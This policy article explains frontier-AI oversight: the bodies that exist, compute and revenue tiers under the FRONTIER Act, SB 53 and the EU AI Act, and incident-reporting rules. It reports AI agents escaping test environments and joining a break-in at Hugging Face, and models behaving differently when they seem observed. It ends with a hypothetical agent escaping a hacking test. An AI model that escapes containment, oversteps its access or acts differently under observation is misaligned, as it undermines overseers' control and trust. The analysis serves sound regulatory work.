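# Oversight bodies for frontier AI: tiered reporting, mandatory audits and the people who staff them

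## What an oversight body does and which ones exist

An oversight body for frontier AI is an outside institution that gathers and checks information about the companies that train the most capable AI systems, then acts on what it finds or passes the findings to someone who can. Banking, aviation and medicine have had such bodies for generations, but in AI they are new and mostly incomplete. The European Union's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and no US federal statute yet gives any agency the job of supervising these companies.

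A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a chemistry question, so nobody can list its uses in advance. Legislators usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure than capability. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the many firms that use it or build products on it. Oversight concentrates on developers because they hold the training records and the unreleased versions, which those other firms normally don't see.

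The severe risks at issue, which most bills call catastrophic risks, are that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. California's statute sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. That last condition matters to overseers because a system may behave differently when it is not being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects on the models' behaviour were small on average, but answers tended to be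 more cautious when the person seemed to work at an AI lab.

A safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. It typically names a dangerous capability, a test for it, and the safeguards the company promises to have in place before going further. Because the company writes the framework itself, an outsider can check whether it kept its promises and still not know whether those promises were adequate.

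Two things made outside checks urgent in 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and into other organisations' real systems. In the best-known case, some 700 agents running on OpenAI models took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported similar events in its own tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The developers then asked for checks themselves. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the frontier companies, with access comparable to that of each company's own risk teams and a right to publish, according to Krywko. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for shared safety standards and complains that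 it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable ones. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want shared standards, since it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it calls a real competitive cost. Its complaint is still fair, because no developer can audit another.

### Five functions

Oversight covers several jobs, and an institution can do some of them without the rest. In US car safety, one agency does nearly all of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It can also order a recall. For AI, it helps to separate five functions.

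Setting standards means deciding what a developer must do and how much risk is too much. In frontier AI, a statute often requires the developer to have a safety framework but leaves the developer to decide what it contains. If an oversight body can only enforce the framework as written, the developer sets most of the standards.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two channels through which facts about a developer can reach an oversight body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. A company that would rather keep quiet can leave an information-sharing exchange without legal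 penalty, but if a law requires it to report an incident, failing to do so is an offence or at least a breach.

Verifying means checking the developer's account against something the developer did not write, such as the body's own tests, raw records or interviews with staff. Reading a report closely is not verification, even when the reader is an expert. Running only the tests the developer chose falls between the two.

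An oversight body acts when it changes what happens next, by imposing a fine, ordering the repair of a safeguard or halting a release. A body without these powers can still act in a weaker way, but only if it passes its findings to a prosecutor or minister who has those powers.

Accounting to the public means telling citizens and legislators what the body found and did, in enough detail for them to judge both the developer and the overseer. This function conflicts with the others because developers may disclose more when they expect secrecy, and some test results would be useful to an attacker. These reasons justify withholding details but not withholding everything, since the public would then have to trust both the company and the overseer without evidence.

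The core functions of an oversight body are receiving, verifying and acting. A legislature can set the standards, and a parliamentary committee can do some of the public accounting, but an institution that lacks one of the core functions needs a partner that has it. These functions also distinguish oversight bodies from related institutions. A standards institute writes measurement methods and guidelines for voluntary use, and can do so without knowing anything about a particular company. A research institute such as Transluce chooses its own questions and publishes the answers, but a developer may refuse it access and ignore its results. Courts have the strongest powers to act, but they wait for someone to bring a case, usually after the harm, and work from the evidence the parties present. An institution's label doesn't settle whether it does oversight, since one of the bodies below is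 part of a standards institute but tests individual models.

### The bodies in place in December 2026

| Body | Functions it performs | Functions it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (part of the European Commission) | Oversees a code of practice; receives incident reports and can demand information; may evaluate models; may fine, restrict or recall; answers to the public through the Commission | None on paper; by early November its publicly known enforcement steps against frontier developers were requests for information |
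| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models that developers share voluntarily; publishes research | Binding standards, compulsory reports, power to act |
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | Tests models under voluntary agreements; writes voluntary guidelines | Binding standards, compulsory reports, power to act; public accounting has weakened |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Receives incident reports; sues for penalties; owes a yearly public summary from 2027 | Verifying |
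| New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General (from January 2027) | Receives incident reports; sues for penalties; owes a yearly public report | Verifying by mandatory outside audit |
| Illinois: the state authorities under its frontier AI law | Receive incident reports; rely on yearly independent audits from 2028 | Verifying until 2028, and after that it depends on outside auditors |

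The EU AI Office comes closest to the full set. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Fines are capped at 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, a remark that Cornelißen calls new in connection with actual incidents (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The office has so far taken milder steps. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on the models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for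 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Those channels have not worked as well as the table might suggest. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been filing incident reports but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, ECO reports. If she is right, a legal duty to report cannot close the gap alone, since a company can only report what it has noticed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all. The office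 also has work beyond frontier models. Since 2 December it has shared with national authorities the enforcement of a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The British and American institutes are better than most overseers at testing models, but they depend on developers' goodwill to do it. The American institute, CAISSI, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, consists of voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. It includes no power to compel anyone. CAISSI must also guard American technology against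 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits poorly with its job of examining that technology. Its early agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May. These agreements give CAISSI broad access, but the companies can withdraw it.

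CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News, the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, although NIST lists a guide to incident readiness that the centre released under its new name. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports on how safely particular systems perform, which are the documents that matter for public accounting.

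State legislatures have set the duties, developers write their own frameworks, and existing state offices handle everything else. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, Illinois requires yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to a summary of a blog post by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An attorney general can sue over a late or false report. But California gives neither its emergency office nor its attorney general a standing team to test models, so a plausible but false report could go unnoticed unless an employee spoke up.

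The American arrangements cover most of the five functions but divide them between federal and state bodies. The federal centre can examine a model but has no power to act on the result. The states can act, but they have little means of examining models themselves, and the centre is not required to tell them what it finds.

### The pending federal bill and the midterm elections

The main federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925), which would connect these functions. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a federal Under Secretary, who would also license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the largest developers would have to retain for continuing assessment. The US Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who opt in, could seek penalties of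 up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

None of this is law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and had gone no further by early September. If it does not pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Passage by then looks unlikely because Congress has a crowded schedule. Government funding runs out after 11 December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), and the AI provisions that lawmakers are trying to attach to the year-end defence bill concern chip exports.

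The November midterm elections changed what a successor bill would probably contain. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

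The biggest change concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. The July bill aimed for a uniform national standard, which its sponsors said would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision would displace only less strict state laws. The choice between the two could decide whether the offices in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield keep any role in frontier AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) calls broad preemption unlikely in the new Congress. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed it, and 26 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in September. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law as a state senator, will sit in the House.

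The majorities do not guarantee a statute. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Democrats do not hold two-thirds of either. President Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures, such as an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. His new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, has 120 days to report to him, and its reported charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A recommendation in favour would make a reporting law easier to pass.

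Congress can investigate without a new law, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members has also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Those contacts give the caucus no right of access, so it will see only what they choose to show it. A committee with subpoena power can demand documents, but it would still need people who can test a model.

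## Sorting developers into tiers

A tier is a class of developers with its own set of duties. Tiers let a legislature require continuing outside assessment of a company that spends billions on AI without requiring it of a university laboratory. The drawback is that a developer just below the boundary between two tiers may be as dangerous as one just above it.

Legislators can sort developers by four measures: training compute, revenue, spending and capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Revenue and spending describe the company rather than its models. Capability, meaning what a model can do when tested, is the closest to the danger but the hardest to measure. The American laws and bills mostly start with compute, then use revenue or spending to decide which developers get the heavier duties.

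### How to calculate training compute

A common rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token.

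For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. To cross 10²⁶ with the same model, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on tasks and the developer rewards good results. The FRONTIER Act counts that stage, along with fine-tuning. Neither the formula nor the bill counts the computing a finished model uses to answer a question, although a model often does better when it can work for longer.

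### Thresholds in law and in pending bills

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as the National Law Review explains. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three as one emerging framework with largely shared definitions. Utah's HB 286 had the same two thresholds but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

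| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Line for coverage | Money test for heavier duties | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ operations for "systemic risk" | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Legislature |
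| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Under Secretary, upwards only |

The EU sorts models into tiers, while the American rules sort companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, regardless of the company's revenue, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in this class. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

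### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the bill, which Rep. Lori Trahan has published on her website, sorts developers into three tiers. The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must meet all of those in the table below.

| Tier | Test | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report when it releases a model; reports of critical safety incidents |
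| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, which it must follow; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries to the government of risks from internal use; registration and fees |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO); written responses to the corrections it recommends; extra assessments when the Under Secretary orders them |

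A company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. The calculation covers the preceding 36 months and is repeated on the first day of each month. "AI spending" includes development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company books the cost at once or spreads it over years. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers. Since the same chips can both develop and run models, a company near a threshold could benefit considerably from how it divides their cost between the two uses.

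These figures may change. The June draft also had a revenue threshold for the lowest tier, which the July bill dropped. Trahan released an outline of a further revision on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text has not been released.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a laboratory has spent $3 billion in three years, trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned only $10 million in revenue. It has spent three times what the large tier requires, but it fails the revenue test, so the FRONTIER Act leaves it in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a framework, undergo a compliance audit or register. California would not class it as large either. I see no safety reason for this result, and the sponsors' concern for small firms doesn't justify it, since a laboratory that can spend $3 billion can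 afford an auditor. Dropping the revenue test from the large tier would close the gap.

A conglomerate with $200 billion in yearly revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over 36 months is a large developer but not a very large one. An auditor therefore checks whether it follows its own framework, but nobody has to judge whether the framework is good enough. The rolling window makes this gap less serious than it looks. If the company had spent evenly, at about $222 million a month, and then doubled its pace, its 36-month total would reach $10 billion after nine months.

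The conglomerate's corporate structure could matter more. The bill counts affiliates' revenue, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. That is probably a drafting error, because the usual legal definition covers both direct and indirect control. But if a court applied the literal wording, a subsidiary with $8 billion in spending and no sales of its own could drop to the lowest tier.

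A firm can escape the compute thresholds more completely by distilling a rival's model, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can transfer much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. A firm that uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to do this stays below the American thresholds and the EU's presumption. The AI Act's recitals do count computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little if the rival did the expensive training. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

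The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in its emergency powers. An order suspending a dangerous model also applies to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. However, the order binds the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, which would normally leave out an independent rival. Because the bill adds the original training run to any later modification, a start-up that slightly fine-tunes a downloadable frontier model might count as a frontier developer, while a distiller whose model could be just as capable would not.

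The last case is a model that its developer uses only in-house. The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well, because its definition of a frontier model covers models in use as well as those on sale. A large developer must regularly send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* imposes a similar duty. But a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to third parties. The laboratory with $10 million in revenue, if it kept its model to itself, would therefore have to file incident reports and very little else.

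Other laws handle internal use less well. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. In Congress, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, also pending, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, are offered to others, and brought the operator at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out the difficulty with covering systems offered to others. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

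### Does risk concentrate in a few firms?

The argument for tiers assumes that severe risk comes from a few firms, that small firms cannot easily bear the fixed costs of compliance, and that regulators can observe a firm's size. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, relied on the first assumption when he praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

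Thomas wrote in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026) that only a handful of models on the market were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New capabilities also tend to appear first at the companies with the most computing power, but they later spread to other developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Averages over benchmarks can hide a larger gap in a particular skill, and the lag changes with each release. If the estimate is roughly right, monitoring the leading companies gives society some warning of a dangerous capability but doesn't stop it from spreading.

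Smaller developers also need less computing power than they once did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. V3 became the base for the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using 1.25 × 10²⁵.

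That projection may be too steep for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues reran experiments on past improvements and found that most of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, so progress for small models had been much slower than the headline rate. This partly supports the concentration premise, though it doesn't account for DeepSeek.

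### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the FRONTIER Act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. The bill also requires each threshold to be set at the level that best covers the developers who present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account factors that include advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances let a developer build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, meeting this requirement would call for a lower compute threshold, which the Under Secretary has no power to set.

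The upward-only rule fits badly with the bill's purpose. Like California's law, the bill defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, and a threshold meant to prevent a fixed harm should fall as causing that harm takes fewer resources. An upward-only rule would make more sense if the aim were to watch the most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do, since the threshold should then rise as the leading developers scale up.

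The restriction is defensible because it stops an agency from extending its reach to universities and start-ups without a vote in Congress, which could always lower the threshold itself. The sponsors clearly share this concern. In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office presented the June draft as a way to concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier and exempt open-source developers, start-ups and organisations with few resources. (The July bill has no exemption for open models as such, so a developer that publishes its weights is exempt only if it falls below the thresholds.) But Congress is slow, and a gap in coverage that opens between two model generations could last for years. Dollar thresholds need to rise with inflation. For compute, letting the agency move the threshold in either direction, with public comment and a limit on each reduction,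 would address most of the concern about overreach.

California's arrangement is more flexible in principle. Goodwin notes that the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, and these can broaden or narrow them. The legislature still has to adopt any changes.

### Fixed costs and small developers

Writing a framework or hiring an auditor costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the same requirements burden the small company more. The size of that burden depends on whether it is measured against revenue or AI spending. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million (an invented figure), and a company earns $50 million and spends $1 billion on AI over 36 months. Its audits over that period would cost $15 million, which is 30% of its revenue but 1.5% of its AI spending.

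Spending is the better measure, because a developer that can pay for a frontier training run can usually raise money for an audit too. Thomas similarly considers the cost of joining an industry body trivial next to that of frontier-scale compute. Industry representatives tend to put the burden higher. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on a panel in December that inconsistent requirements could be particularly costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a trade group's assertion, and it concerns differences between states, which tiers do not remove.

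The fixed-cost argument therefore justifies exempting developers that train no frontier models, which the compute threshold already does. It is much weaker as a reason to spare a multibillion-dollar laboratory. A shortage of assessors is a better reason for keeping the top tier small. If only a few organisations can judge whether a safety framework is adequate, it makes sense for them to assess the biggest developers first. The FRONTIER Act accounts for the shortage by starting top-tier assessments one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has capacity to take on a client.

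### How observable size is

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips and choose the amount of data. A law based on compute can therefore apply while the model is still in training, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover a company that has only begun a training run. This is a major advantage over alternatives such as revenue, which comes later, if at all.

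The regulator, however, may not know a developer's compute or spending. Private companies don't have to publish full accounts, and leading developers often keep their training figures secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would register their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their training compute or AI spending. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the large developers that had registered, and would have to work out from other evidence who was missing. In practice, companies would sort themselves into tiers. Requiring a short sworn statement of compute and spending from every developer above a somewhat lower threshold would be a cheap remedy.

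A firm-level measure such as total spending shows the scale of a developer's effort even if the developer divides its work among several models that each stay under a compute threshold. Spending also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting model weights from theft. Thomas contrasts the EU's compute floor with the compound financial triggers in a policy paper by Anthropic, and warns that incumbents have an interest in where the boundary falls. A large company may want a high threshold to escape duties, or a low one to burden its rivals.

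### Capability as the trigger

A capability trigger would impose duties on a developer when its model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help. It would treat a company that distills another company's model the same as the company it copied, and it would not become obsolete as training became more efficient. Thomas proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for now, which the supervising agency would update and eventually replace with a capability test.

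Sorting developers by what their models can do requires someone to test the models. A developer that never looks for a dangerous capability will not find one, so a rule that depends on the developer's own results rewards it for not looking. If the government runs the test, it needs access to the model before it knows whether the law entitles it to access. Results also depend on the tester's skill and effort, because a model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools or more time. Models may also behave somewhat differently under test, as in the Transluce experiment. A company planning a training run cannot know which duties it will have if they depend on what the finished model can do.

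These problems count against using capability as the only trigger, but a regulator could still use it alongside compute. A compute threshold could cover the largest models automatically, and the regulator could designate others based on test results. The EU already has a version of this. Thomas would allow case-by-case designation only for companies plainly structured to evade the rules, which might miss a developer that distills a dangerous model with no intent to evade them. The FRONTIER Act has no designation power, and I think this omission matters more than exactly where the Act sets any of its thresholds.

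Designation would work best for models on the market, which the regulator's staff can try themselves. For models used only inside the company, they would have to rely on compute and spending figures until the developer or one of its employees told them more.

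## What developers report, and to whom

Reporting duties require a developer to tell an oversight body what outsiders cannot see. The requirements vary by company and by reader, so the public, the regulator and an outside auditor may each receive a different version of the same document.

Under California's SB 53, the public gets a safety framework and a transparency report, from which the developer may cut sensitive passages. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and periodic summaries of internal risk, both exempt from the public records law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It does not receive the cut passages, which the developer simply has to keep for five years. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so there may be no auditor to read them either.

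The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information. Under the July text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of any document a developer publishes with redactions, and compliance auditors would have access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. But the text contains a drafting error. The audit clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which contradicts the general rule that the Under Secretary receives unredacted copies. If the audit clause prevailed, the Under Secretary would have the developer's full framework but only a redacted report on whether the developer had followed it.

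In the European Union, developers report mainly to the regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European citizens depend partly on American law for information about American models.

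### Four kinds of report

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't specify how good or detailed the coverage must be. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

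This rewards boilerplate, wording so general that no conduct could contradict it. The Attorney General can enforce a company's promise to withhold any model that passes a named biological test, but can do almost nothing with a promise to "consider biological risk using expert judgement", even though that promise arguably covers the subject. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

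A developer can also rewrite a precise framework to fit what it wants to do. SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish the change and a justification for it. Suppose a company finds on 1 March that its new model exceeds a risk threshold. It raises the threshold that day, releases the model on 2 March and publishes its reasons on 31 March. It could argue that it had complied with its framework throughout, and the law sets no standard for judging its justification. A better rule would prevent developers from weakening a framework until some weeks after they publish the proposed change, except in emergencies.

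Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model. Every frontier developer in California must state basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. Under the FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers must include their risk assessments, but only those they conducted under a framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it could leave that part of the report empty.

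The two texts also treat false statements differently. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The FRONTIER Act bans only knowing falsehoods in the transparency report, although general federal law against lying to an agency would cover the documents sent to the Under Secretary. Both allow for honest and reasonable mistakes.

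The confidential summary of risk from internal use is the only regular report that covers models the company has not released. Under both California's law and the FRONTIER Act, large developers send one every three months by default. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the emergency office, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would have to agree. Each summary is based on the developer's own risk assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum, a company has a reason to do a careless one or skip it.

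These summaries may also go unread. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. The clause that lets the office forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government doesn't mention the summaries either. Arnold and Llerena object to such restrictions because internal assessments may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security. The FRONTIER Act is better here because it would require the Under Secretary to review every summary and would let state attorneys general opt in to receive them.

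### Incident deadlines

The deadlines for incident reports vary from two days to fifteen when the incident poses no imminent danger.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general; law enforcement for the 24-hour report |
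| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | Awareness or reasonable belief, in the original text | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

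The trade association CCIA lists New York's incident reporting deadline as 72 hours in a comparison of the original Act with SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the Act close to California's law but kept a shorter incident deadline.

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq guide for company lawyers, points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover". Suppose an engineer notices strange network traffic on 1 June and the security team connects it to a break-in on 20 June. The California deadline is 16 June if the period starts on the first date, but 5 July if it starts on the second. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" test is clearer because it depends on what a sensible person would have concluded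 from the known facts, though a slow internal investigation could still delay the report.

The bill requires developers to notify the Under Secretary within 72 hours, "except as provided" in the clause on imminent danger. That clause sets a 24-hour deadline but mentions only law enforcement. If the exception is read literally, reports of the most urgent incidents would go to law enforcement and might never reach the Under Secretary. The sponsors presumably meant developers to file the 24-hour notice in addition to the ordinary report, and a few added words would make that clear.

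### A break-in with no injuries

Suppose that on a Monday an agent in an internal hacking test finds a flaw in its test environment, gets onto the internet and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $200,000. The developer works out what happened at 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, but the agent took no weights and injured nobody. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a $200,000 clean-up is far below the statute's $1 billion threshold. The third is loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or bodily injury.

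The only remaining ground for an incident report is deception. The agent must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has to report the incident to the state only if all these conditions are met. On the facts so far they probably are not, because an agent can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The break-in might still appear in the next quarterly summary if the developer's risk assessment covers it.

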